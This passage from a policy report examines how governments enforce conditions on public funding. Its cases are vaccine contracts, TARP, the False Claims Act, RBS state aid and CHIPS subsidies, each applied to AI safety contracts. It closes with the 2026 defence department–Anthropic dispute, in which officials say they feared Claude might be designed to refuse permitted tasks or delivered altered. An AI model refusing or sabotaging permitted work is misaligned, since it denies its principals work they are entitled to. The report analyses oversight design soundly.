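How much the public lost depends on the right in question. No agency had used its march-in rights in the 40 years before the pandemic. In 2004, campaigners and members of Congress asked the National Institutes of Health to use them on Norvir, an HIV drug, because of its price. The agency refused because the manufacturer had met the standard by making the drug widely available, according to JD Supra. Perrone (2022) argues that even the full Bayh-Dole rights do little to help the public get or afford a vaccine. Companies thus removed a power that officials had shown no willingness to use, although an unused power can still influence a negotiation.

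The free licence was probably the greater loss. A government that holds one can hire another manufacturer if its supplier falls behind or overcharges, at least for the parts of the product that the licence covers. This is a realistic option in a crisis, and giving it up reduces the government's leverage. Price became a problem later. The first federal orders for Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines cost roughly $15 to $20 a dose, and Americans got them free. When federal purchasing ended in 2023, both companies set list prices above $100. The government had controlled the price by buying the doses, so it lost that control when it stopped buying.

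### Moderna and the duty to disclose funding

The government's other Bayh-Dole rights depend heavily on the duty to disclose, because it can use them only if it knows which patents they cover. In August 2020 Knowledge Ecology International complained that Moderna had not mentioned federal support in any of the patents the group had examined. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had been funding the company's work on messenger RNA, the technology behind its vaccine, since 2013. DARPA said it would look into the matter.

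The complaint alone does not prove a breach. Moderna had private investors as well as public grants, and it could argue that it made the inventions with private money or before the public project began. To settle the question, an official would have to compare laboratory records with the dates and scope of each grant. An outside group can search patents for a missing statement but cannot inspect those records.

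This duty takes only one sentence in a patent application to meet, but nobody routinely checked for it. The patent office does not compare applications with grant records, and the funding agency mostly relies on the company to report its inventions. The question came up only because a small campaign group searched the patents seven years after the funding began.

The same group asked BARDA to enforce a term in its contract with Moderna, arguing that the company was charging taxpayers twice, once for the vaccine's research and again for its doses. The law firm Haug Partners noted that the outcome depended on whether BARDA would find that Moderna had complied, and whether the government would then choose to exercise its march-in rights. The campaigners could not enforce the contract term or exercise the march-in rights themselves.

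### Did light conditions buy speed?

Officials who accepted weak terms in 2020 have a strong defence. Thousands of people were dying every day, so a month of negotiation could have led to more deaths than any clause would have prevented. The gamble also worked, and people in Britain were getting an effective vaccine within a year of the first cases. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, the summary of the UK inquiry's report on vaccines, notes that a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to develop and calls the Covid-19 vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories. Hello Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"* reports that the inquiry cited a study crediting the vaccination programme with saving nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland.

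This success does not show that the light conditions caused the speed. Starmer (2026), responding to the inquiry as prime minister, credited Britain's life sciences industry, its public health services and their staff. Oxford's scientists had also spent years on the underlying technology before the pandemic. The contracts were also not light in every respect. Oxford and AstraZeneca agreed on the outline of their partnership within weeks and included the no-profit promise in the licence that followed. This is some evidence that negotiating a demanding condition need not take long.

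The defence is convincing for delivery penalties, because no manufacturer could have known its yield in the spring of 2020. It is much weaker for other terms. Naming the World Health Organization as the judge of when the pandemic ended would have taken one sentence, as would keeping the words "on reasonable terms". Officials could have waited until after the emergency to check patents for a funding statement. Companies may have resisted some of these terms, and they had leverage because many governments were competing for the same doses, but that is a different problem from a shortage of time.

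### Writing for an outcome nobody can specify yet

The Brussels ruling suggests how to make a duty of effort enforceable. With only the general definition of best reasonable efforts, the judge would have had to compare AstraZeneca with a hypothetical company of the same size. But she could also apply two more concrete terms, because the contract named a factory and included the company's warranty that it had no conflicting obligations to others. A funder that cannot specify a result can still specify some of the resources that a serious attempt requires, and forbid the recipient from promising them to anyone else.

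An AI company's promise of "best reasonable efforts to make the model safe" would have the same weakness as the EU's clause. The contract could also require the company to give a named team a set amount of computing power for safety work, and forbid it from moving the team or the computing power to a product launch. A judge could establish whether the company had provided these resources, although they would not guarantee a safe model, just as access to Oxford Biomedica did not guarantee 300 million doses.

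The duty should also become stricter as uncertainty falls. Before the trials ended, AstraZeneca could reasonably promise only to try to deliver. Once regulators had approved the vaccine and the factories had been running for a few months, the company could commit to quantities, and it did so in the settlement. The EU needed a lawsuit to get that commitment because the original contract set no date or event at which the parties had to replace estimates with firm figures. A contract for AI safety could require the company to propose measurable limits within, say, 60 days of finishing a model's first round of tests, and let the funder withhold the next payment until the two sides agree on them.

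Somebody also has to decide when such a trigger has occurred. Some of AstraZeneca's contracts let the company decide when the pandemic had ended, although it had a financial interest in the decision. A developer would have a similar interest in whether its own model was judged dangerous enough for stricter rules to apply. The contract should give that decision to an outside body and name a substitute in case that body closes or declines to decide.

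## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Even if an independent body decides when a trigger has occurred, the company may still ignore the condition if a breach would pay. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will comply if

p × (F + C) > G

A company can expect to lose from a breach if the penalty plus the cost of losing its remaining support, multiplied by the chance that the funder finds and punishes the breach, exceeds the gain. If a company would gain $10 million from a breach and has a one-in-five chance of being punished, the penalty and the lost support must add up to more than $50 million.

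| Term | What it depends on | Drafting decisions that change it |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of punishment | Whether someone notices the breach, can prove it and acts on it | How measurable the obligation is, who can inspect, who decides on penalties |
| F, the penalty | Fines, damages, loss of control, consequences for individual managers | The remedies clause and the laws that apply to the contract |
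| C, the lost support | How much the funder still has to provide, and whether it would really stop | The form of support and the payment schedule |
| G, the gain from a breach | What it costs the company to comply | The choice of condition and how much it demands |

The chance that a breach is penalised, p, is easy to overestimate because it is the product of three chances. If a funder has an 80% chance of noticing a breach, an 80% chance of proving it and a 20% chance of being willing to act, p is only about 13%. Noticing and proving every breach would raise p only to 20%, so this funder should work on its willingness to act.

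The other terms can change during the contract. C shrinks with each payment, and an AI developer's G could jump when a competitor releases a better model. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although a chief executive may be willing to risk a fine that the shareholders would pay. It covers only breaches, not a lawful exit through repayment.

### Six missed dividends

TARP provides unusually good evidence on how firms respond to a penalty with a fixed trigger. Participating banks owed the Treasury a dividend every quarter. They could miss one without defaulting, but the consequences grew as they missed more. After one missed payment, a bank could not pay dividends to its ordinary shareholders. After three, the Treasury monitored it more closely. After five, the Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, though the bank could refuse. After six, the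 Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors.

Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Carrot and the Stick*, examined how banks behaved as they approached that last threshold. They counted the bank-quarters (one bank observed in one quarter) at each number of missed payments outstanding. The count fell by 3.4% between four and five missed payments, but by 24% between five and six. No other restriction began at six, so the drop suggests that banks were trying to avoid having the directors appointed.

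The quarterly changes show the same pattern. A bank that had missed one, two or three payments added 0.77 to 0.80 missed payments on average in the next quarter. The average fell to 0.64 for banks that had missed four and to 0.42 for those that had missed five, then rose back to 0.77 once banks had missed six. These averages include banks that paid off some of what they owed. The pattern remained when Mücke and colleagues controlled for the date and each bank's size, profits, capital and bad loans.

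They explain it with a simple model of a manager who enjoys running the bank without government directors. Each quarter the manager chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that the bank will have the cash to pay. The effort costs the manager ke²/2, where k measures how hard it is to find the money. The best choice is

e = β[V(n) − V(n+1)]/k

where V(n) is what the manager's position is worth after n missed payments, and β is the weight the manager gives to the next quarter. Another missed payment costs the manager more as the threshold approaches, so effort rises. Beyond the threshold the manager has lost the benefit for good, and effort falls to zero.

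Real banks could regain the benefit, but doing so was expensive. Most had to pay every missed dividend before the Treasury lost its right to appoint directors, so one more payment achieved little. Any penalty with a single large threshold has this weakness. A safety contract needs either further penalties for a company that has already crossed the threshold or a manageable way for the company to return to good standing.

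The threat worked even though nobody had designed it with much care. In an online appendix, Mücke and colleagues report that Treasury officials had included the clause because it was standard in the industry. The officials realised that they had no procedure for choosing directors only when the first banks became eligible.

### What the directors did

In total, 162 banks became eligible for government directors, and the Treasury appointed 26 directors at 16 of them. The effect of these appointments is hard to measure because the Treasury did not choose the banks at random. Mücke and colleagues therefore matched each bank that received a director with up to four TARP banks that never did but had nearly the same estimated likelihood of receiving one. They estimated this likelihood from each bank's revenue, capital, loan-to-deposit ratio and whether it was listed on a stock exchange. They then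 compared how the two groups changed between the four years before an appointment and the years after it.

Return on assets rose by 1.08 percentage points more at banks with Treasury directors than at the matched banks, and bad loans as a share of all loans fell by 3.44 percentage points more. Chief executives' pay fell by about a quarter relative to the matched banks. The directors had no clear effect on capital ratios or on how often chief executives lost their jobs.

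These effects are large, but only 12 of the 16 banks had a close enough match, and matching cannot correct for factors missing from the data. The Treasury may have picked banks whose problems a good director could fix, or banks that were about to recover anyway. The researchers tested the second possibility by also matching banks on earlier performance, and the results held. The improvements in profits and bad loans also held when they compared only banks that had missed six payments. Even so, Pezone (2023), one of the four researchers, says they cannot make a definitive causal claim. In the published version, Mücke and colleagues (2024) write only that appointments "were associated with" better performance and lower pay.

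The banks seem to have found the directors useful, since 16 of the 26 stayed on after their banks had left TARP and only three left before or soon after the exit. This makes it less likely that chief executives improved their banks just to get rid of the directors. Investors appear to have liked them too. When the Treasury announced its first appointments in July 2011, shares in other TARP banks that had missed payments rose by about 3% to 4% relative to shares in those that had missed none.

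The penalty therefore fell on the managers, who decided whether the bank paid, and apparently did not harm the bank itself. A funder needs this kind of penalty when it cannot let the company fail. But the directors did not quickly restore the dividends. Nine of the banks in Banking Exchange's list, *TARP participants with Treasury-appointed directors on their boards*, had missed between 12 and 16 payments.

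Government-appointed directors might do less for AI safety than they did for bank profits. The Treasury's appointees had to act in the interests of the bank and all its shareholders. That duty fitted the Treasury's aim of getting paid, but a director with the same duty at an AI company might have to weigh a safety test against the profits from an early release. A contract would have to give that director specific powers, such as access to test results and the right to report them to the government.

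### Why the Treasury rarely used the power

The Treasury appointed directors at only about one in ten eligible banks. When seven banks had missed six payments, it indicated that it would not appoint directors, according to Retail Banker International's *Missed TARP payments continue to rise*. It also said it would prioritise banks in which it had invested more than $25 million. In Mücke and colleagues' statistical analysis, a bank's size was the only consistent predictor of whether it received directors.

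The Treasury had reasonable grounds for this restraint. It had to hire search firms and vet candidates, which took time and money and was hard to justify for a tiny bank. Officials also did not want to look as if they were nationalising the banks, or to discourage other banks from taking part. Discretion let them decide case by case whether an appointment was worthwhile.

Discretion also made the threat depend on whether banks believed officials would act. Mücke and colleagues found that banks reacted when this kind of threat seemed more real. Citigroup had added independent directors in 2009 as part of a deal with the government, and in October 2012 its new chairman forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Only two banks eligible for Treasury directors had bought back their shares and left TARP in the previous two years, but 15 did so in the next two, while exits by other banks slowed.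 Pandit's dismissal may not explain all of this, since TARP's higher dividend rate began to apply in late 2013, and banks already behind on payments may have been more affected by the increase.

In 2013 the Treasury announced that it had stopped appointing directors, although it appointed two more at one bank in February 2014. According to Pezone, banks that had missed fewer than six payments then let their capital ratios fall. They had apparently been holding extra capital so that they could keep paying. The contracts had not changed, but the probability that the Treasury would respond to missed payments by appointing directors had fallen close to zero.

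The Treasury had also been selling its shares in small banks to private investors since 2012, and the right to appoint directors passed to the buyers. SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) criticises these auctions. Of the 185 banks whose shares were auctioned, 74 could not pay their dividends at the time. The new owners' power to appoint a director encouraged banks to buy them out, sometimes within weeks and at a profit to the investors, who had no duty to support lending or local jobs. A government that sold its stake in an AI company could lose its safety rights in the same way, so the contract should keep those rights separate from the shares.

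### Who watched the Treasury

Congress set up two new bodies to oversee TARP and also gave GAO an oversight role. The special inspector general, SIGTARP, could audit the programme, subpoena documents and investigate crimes, and prosecutors then took the cases to court. The Congressional Oversight Panel could hold hearings and publish reports but not issue subpoenas. GAO audited the programme's accounts and reported regularly on its performance.

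SIGTARP was effective as a law enforcement agency. By the time it closed, its investigations had led to the recovery of more than $11.4 billion and the prosecution of 476 people, according to its *Letter from the Special Inspector General*. Courts sentenced 328 of them to prison, including 75 bankers. Authorities also took enforcement action against 25 companies and other organisations.

These totals are a poor measure of how well banks complied with their conditions, because they mostly count other offences. They include 121 people convicted of scams related to TARP's mortgage programme, as well as fraud in the demolition of abandoned houses. Crimes like these are easier to prosecute than a bank's failure to lend more, because the law defines them precisely and they have an identifiable victim.

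The UCB case is closer to the bank rescue. The bank hid losses and then failed, losing $300 million of TARP money. SIGTARP's *Notable Investigations* describes how investigators compared the bank's data with a list of warning signs they had developed, instead of looking only for traditional kinds of bank fraud. Some electronics securing a major loan turned out to be fake. A court sentenced the former chief credit officer to eight years in prison, but only after the public's money had been lost.

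SIGTARP's checks were weaker when it had to rely on what banks told it. In its 2009 audit of compliance with the pay rules, it reviewed only the answers and documents that the firms had supplied and certified. The Treasury had announced reporting requirements for those rules in January 2009, but they never took effect because the incoming administration froze new regulations before they were published. As a result, the pay rules went several months without a proper system for checking compliance.

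The three overseers made it more likely that someone would notice a problem, but none of them could make the Treasury enforce a condition. SIGTARP urged the Treasury to appoint directors at troubled banks and to check a bank's health before selling its shares. The Treasury rejected both recommendations, saying that it would act as a passive investor. The law required it either to fix the problems that SIGTARP identified or to certify to Congress that no action was needed, and it could always choose to certify.

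This division of labour can be sensible, because auditors who could overrule the Treasury would end up running the rescue without answering for its results. A middle course would be to make some penalties automatic. For example, if an AI company failed to deliver a test report on time, the next payment could stop until an independent inspector confirmed that the test had taken place. Officials could still release the money early, but they would have to do so openly.

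Congress at least kept SIGTARP in place for as long as the programme lasted. The final investment was repaid in September 2023, according to CBO (2024), and SIGTARP issued its last quarterly report after the end of that year. By then, administering TARP had cost $2.1 billion, the U.S. Treasury reported, or about half a percent of the money the programme had paid out.

### When a false statement costs more than the grant

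The False Claims Act can cost a company far more than the usual grant remedies. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. If a company obtained $50 million through a false statement and the court treated the whole sum as lost, the company would owe $150 million plus the penalty for each claim.

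The Act also raises the chance of detection. Mann, in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, explains that the Act's qui tam provisions let private individuals sue on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knows that a company skipped a safety test therefore has a reason to report it, even if no inspector would have found out.

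A grant can trigger the Act by requiring an officer to certify specific facts before each payment, as Intel's chip agreement does. If the officer certifies that a model has passed a test that never took place, the statement is plainly false. It is harder to decide whether a company makes a false claim when it requests payment without disclosing a breach. Lawyers call this implied false certification.

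The leading ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts had died after treatment at a mental health clinic that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Her parents learned that some staff were unlicensed and lacked proper supervision. The clinic had nevertheless billed using codes for specific services and types of professional. An appeals court held that every bill implicitly promised compliance with the relevant rules.

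The Supreme Court unanimously accepted implied certification but set a narrower test. A company can be liable if its claim makes specific statements about what it provided, and those statements are misleading because they omit a breach of a material requirement. A requirement is material if it would influence the decision to pay. Labelling a clause a condition of payment does not by itself make it material, as Holland & Knight's *Supreme Court* (2016) points out. The Act also does not punish ordinary breaches of contract. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the appeals court again let the parents' lawsuit proceed.

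The government's own behaviour is important evidence under this test. If it consistently refuses to pay when companies break a rule, that suggests the rule is material. But paying in full while knowing about a breach is "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material, according to the ruling, which the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Predictable but Disappointing Outcome of Universal Health Services v. United States* quotes. So an official who pays an AI company despite a missed test, perhaps to keep a popular project on schedule, could weaken the government's case against that company and others for years. If officials have to make an exception, they should record why and say that the requirement still matters.

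The Act has other gaps. It excludes tax claims, so it does not cover a company that wrongly takes a tax credit. A company that openly admits it has missed a test has not made a false statement, so the government must punish it under the contract instead. It is also hard to prove that a company lied when it certified something as vague as "reasonable efforts" to make a model safe.

Whistleblower suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida found that they violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officers because they let private people use government power. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent two other constitutional arguments back to the judge, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts,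 according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If the challengers won, the government could still bring its own cases, but it would lose much of the help it gets from insiders. A safety contract should therefore include its own inspection rights and protection for whistleblowers.

### Letting an outsider set the conditions

In the United States, the government that rescues a firm also enforces the conditions, and it may lose money by doing so. EU law separates these roles. A member state that wants to rescue a company must generally get the European Commission's approval for the aid, because subsidies can give the company an unfair advantage over competitors. Capital for failing banks has typically counted as state aid, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The state proposes commitments on the company's behalf, and the Commission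 makes them binding when it approves the aid. If the company misuses the aid, the Commission can order the state to recover it.

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) shows how this works. Britain, then an EU member, put £45.5 billion into the bank in 2008 and 2009 and came to own most of it. In December 2009 the Commission approved the rescue on condition that RBS sell several businesses, including its insurance arm and about 300 branches that served many small companies. The branch sale was meant to create a stronger competitor to RBS, one of Britain's largest lenders to small companies. The deadline was the end of 2013. If RBS missed it, an independent trustee could take over the sale and accept any price.

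RBS sold the insurance arm, but the branches were much harder to sell. The Spanish bank Santander agreed to buy them in 2010, then withdrew in October 2012 after long difficulties separating the branches' computer systems from those of the rest of RBS. The Commission extended the deadline to the end of 2017. RBS tried to turn the branches into an independent bank called Williams & Glyn, but gave up in August 2016.

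In February 2017 the British government, which still owned more than 70% of RBS, proposed a substitute. The Commission opened an investigation, consulted other banks and accepted a revised package that September. RBS kept the branches and paid £775 million to help its competitors. £425 million of this went into a fund to improve other banks' services for small companies, and £350 million helped RBS's business customers switch to those banks.

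The Commission had strong penalties available but little reason to use them. A trustee could not easily have sold branches whose computer systems nobody had managed to separate. Ordering Britain to recover the aid could have brought down the bank that the aid had saved. In terms of the test, F and C were very large on paper, but p was close to zero for the harshest penalties. A smaller penalty for each month of delay would have been more credible.

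The condition still had some force because Britain could not drop it alone. The British government would have benefited financially from sparing RBS the cost of the sale, but it had to persuade an institution that owned no shares in the bank, and that institution insisted on an alternative that served the same purpose. By contrast, the US Treasury needed nobody's permission when it stopped appointing directors in 2013, and the banks gave nothing in return.

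## Keeping conditions in force after the award: the semiconductor subsidies

Britain needed the European Commission's consent to change the conditions on RBS. The US Commerce Department needed only the company's agreement to change most terms of a chip award, and it made such changes with 14 companies. That agreement was not enough to change the duties that Congress had written into the CHIPS Act. The chip awards therefore show which conditions a department keeps and which it gives up once it no longer wants all of them.

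### Law, contract terms and preferences

The Act itself bans companies from spending award money on dividends or buybacks, and limits their expansion in China or any other "country of concern" for ten years. It also forbids companies to knowingly do joint research with, or license technology to, certain foreign entities if the technology raises national security concerns.

The department added terms in its February 2023 call for applications. A company that wanted more than $150 million had to submit a plan to provide childcare for its factory and construction workers. It also had to share part of any cash flow that exceeded its own projections by more than an agreed margin, up to 75% of the award. CHIPS for America, the department's subsidy programme, promised to waive profit sharing only in exceptional circumstances.

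Profit sharing was partly meant to get companies to forecast their profits honestly. The department wanted to pay the smallest grant that would make a project go ahead, which gave companies a reason to understate their expected profits. Suppose a company expects a factory to earn $2 billion but forecasts only $1.5 billion to get a larger grant. If the government takes half of everything above $1.6 billion, the company will owe it $200 million. Cancelling the profit-sharing term after the award lets the company keep whatever it gained from a low forecast, and future applicants may expect the same treatment.

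The weakest terms came from the department's preference for companies that promised not to buy back any shares for five years. CHIPS for America's *CHIPS Program Office Approach to Applicant Capital Allocation Policies* (2024) describes how officials negotiated over this preference. They sought stricter limits for larger awards and for companies in weaker financial health, but they might allow buybacks that offset shares issued to employees, or payouts to shareholders once a company had met targets for investment or financial strength. They generally let companies continue their existing dividends, with ordinary increases.

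These exceptions were sensible, since a financially strong company that has built its factories can return cash to shareholders without much harm to the programme. But each company had its own version of the promise, which made it hard for outsiders to know what any of them had agreed to. The legal ban on using award money for such payouts was narrower but the same for everyone.

### The rule behind the clawbacks

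Congress left many details of the limits on foreign activity to the department. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a regulation that took effect that November, supplied the definitions and procedures. It calls the limit on foreign factories the Expansion Clawback and the limit on research and licensing the Technology Clawback.

A company must notify the commerce secretary before it or another member of its corporate group makes a significant deal to expand chip production in a country of concern. It must do so even if it believes the deal falls under an exception, such as those for existing factories that make older types of chip and for some new factories that mainly serve the local market. The Commerce Department then reviews the plan. If the company breaks the condition, the department may recover the full award.

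Requiring companies to give notice before they expand helps reduce undetected breaches. Without that requirement, a company could decide for itself that an expansion was exempt, and officials might learn of the factory only after it had opened. They would then have to argue about what counts as a material expansion, which is much harder than proving that a company never sent a notice.

The Technology Clawback covers a list of technologies that the department published with the rule, and it exempts research already under way. A company might try to avoid the clawback by moving the research to a sister company, so the department can also act when a related company does the prohibited work. In that case, it can recover up to the full award or accept an agreement that reduces the risk.

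NIST had published a draft in March 2023 and received 27 sets of comments, mostly concerned with how the rule would affect ordinary business. It narrowed the definition of joint research considerably. The final version exempts:

- work on international technical standards;
- research within a company or between related companies;
- warranty work and customer support;
- sharing designs with a manufacturer that makes the product on the company's behalf;
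- work needed only to have finished chips assembled, tested or packaged.

NIST also dropped a definition of "affiliate" that covered companies with a 50% voting interest, because the Act set the threshold at 80%. It had proposed a ten-year term for both clawbacks, but commenters questioned its authority to set one for the technology limit. Under the final rule, the duration of that limit is set in each award.

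NIST refused some requests to narrow the rule. Makers of chip equipment wanted to keep collaborating with suppliers of chemicals and materials, and others wanted an exemption for research based on published information. NIST replied that such collaboration and research could still help a country of concern advance its technology. It also declined to limit the rule to foreign companies on existing government lists. That limit would have made compliance easier to check, but one commenter warned that China could easily create small research entities that would be hard to track.

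The largest penalty under the rule is the loss of the award, so a company may profit by breaking the rule and returning the money. One that had received $1 billion and expected to make $3 billion from a prohibited factory would do better to build it. But unlike the threat to withhold tranches, the threat to reclaim the award does not weaken with each payment. The department can demand the whole $1 billion even in the ninth year.

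### Intel exchanges its conditions for shares

Intel signed its award of up to $7.865 billion in November 2024. By the following August it had received about $2.2 billion. The department could still withhold the rest, more than 70% of the money, if Intel fell behind or broke a condition, but it gave up this leverage in a single transaction.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a report to investors about a major event, sets out the exchange. The government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the award early. It would also pay $3.2 billion it had already promised under Secure Enclave, a separate programme to make chips for defence. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). The government therefore put in no new money but took shares for grants Intel had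 expected to keep without giving up ownership.

The second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, lists the changes to the award. Intel no longer had to complete construction milestones before it was paid, although it certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. It also no longer had to share cash flow with the government or follow workforce policies beyond those required by law. Intel received the full $5.7 billion that day.

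| Condition | Where it came from | Intel's award after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No award money for buybacks or dividends | Statute | Kept |
| No significant expansion in countries of concern for ten years | Statute | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing | Statute | Kept |
| Milestones before each payment | Award contract | Removed |
| Sharing cash flow above a threshold | Call for applications | Removed |
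| Childcare and other workforce plans | Call for applications | Removed, except what the law requires |
| Refraining from buybacks with other money | Preference | Not among the terms Intel lists as kept |

The award also still restricts a change of control that would benefit a foreign entity of concern. If Intel breaks one of the remaining conditions, the department may be able to recover some or all of the money.

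### What the government can do with its stake

The shares gave the government little power over how Intel is run. The government took no seat on the board, as Notebookcheck reported, and must generally vote for the board's nominees and recommendations. It can vote freely if a proposal would break the share agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with that agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, and it doesn't have to cast a vote that would be illegal. None of these exceptions would let it support a rival group of directors who promised to build the factories faster.

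The government also received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. This penalty has a clear trigger and would dilute shareholders' stakes, but its size depends on the share price. At $40 a share, the warrants would be worth about $4.8 billion to the government if it used them at once. At $20 or less they would be worth nothing, and Intel might be most tempted to sell a struggling foundry when its share price is that low.

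The agreement also has unusual terms for what happens if the defence money never arrives. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If any shares are still in escrow when the programme ends, the government gets half of them for nothing, whatever the reason for the missing payments, so it could gain from its own failure to pay.

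There was a reasonable financial case for the exchange. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts the discount at about 20% of the market price, so the government's $8.9 billion of payments bought a full holding worth roughly $11 billion. The old profit-sharing term would have paid the government only if particular projects did better than forecast, and only up to a cap, whereas gains on shares are uncapped. Intel presented the purchase as a sign of the administration's confidence in the company's importance to the country. Intel also got the cash at once, which mattered because it was in difficulty.

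Some of the arguments against the deal appear in Intel's own list of risks. The discounted shares diluted existing shareholders, and foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company that earned 76% of its revenue abroad and now had the US government as a major owner. A court or a later administration could also decide that the deal was unauthorised. The larger problem for the programme's original purpose is that the government can make money on its shares even if Intel never finishes the factories, since the share price may rise because Intel cuts spending on them.

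The department had to hold the shares for a year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell those outside escrow, though only in offerings to a broad range of investors. A sale would raise money but would not restore any of the conditions the department gave up.

### Why the statutory terms lasted

Intel's case matches the ranking of legal bases by how hard they are to undo. The duties in the statute survived, while most of the terms that depended on the department's policy disappeared. Removing those terms still took a negotiation, whereas President Trump needed only his signature to revoke a 2025 order on data-centre leases.

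The comparison is imperfect because the administration agreed with some of the terms that survived. It was hostile to Chinese chipmaking and might have kept the limits on expansion even if it had been free to drop them. The workforce terms are better evidence, because the administration had little enthusiasm for the previous government's workforce policies but still removed them "except as required by law". Construction workers on subsidised projects kept their right to prevailing wages because it is in the Act, but childcare plans had no such protection.

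Other recipients fit this pattern less neatly. Judging by GAO's counts, profit sharing seems to have lasted in most of the awards that included it, although it was never in the statute. A contract term can survive if the department has no particular reason to give it up. Childcare was more at risk because the new administration did not value it, as was Intel's profit sharing because the department could get shares in the company instead.

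A statutory duty can also be weak if officials have discretion over it. For example, the department must recover money from projects that miss their target dates, but it can partly waive this duty. Intel's summary of the CHIPS requirements that still apply leaves out the recovery duty and lists only simple prohibitions, which give officials less room to decide that they no longer matter.

Congress could have protected Intel's old conditions by requiring the department to publish any proposed amendment, explain what the public would get in return, and wait 30 days before signing. It could also have prohibited the department from trading certain terms for money or shares. This prohibition is probably the more important protection for AI safety, because a government that accepts shares in a developer in place of a testing requirement might profit from them and still be left with untested models.

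### When the government wants fewer safeguards

Governments can also use conditions on public money to weaken safety. In 2026 the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The dispute was over a purchase rather than a subsidy, and the supplier had imposed the safeguards on its customer. But the government used its power as a buyer much as a funder uses the threat of withdrawing support.

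*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

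That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

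Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

The department mainly argued that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also worried that a company that objected to some uses might one day deliver an altered model that failed during an operation. Officials pointed to a December 2025 meeting at which, they said, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. They also cited an Anthropic executive's question about how the military had used the technology in one operation.

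Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The two limits were much weaker in practice than the argument over them might suggest. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, so it could not detect or stop a breach. Only the department could check whether it was keeping its promise. Still, the department thought the limits important enough to fight over, and they gave military lawyers and officials definite rules to follow.

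### What the courts have decided so far

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet one of the two laws' definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The day after the designation, a senior defence official had told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with believing the company was a dangerous saboteur.

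Lin left the department free to buy its AI from someone else but objected to the much broader penalties. The government's lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

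Anthropic had less success challenging the designation under the second law in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

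Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The courts applied different laws to the designation, but they disagree directly about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its views.

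For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

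### Leverage outside the contract

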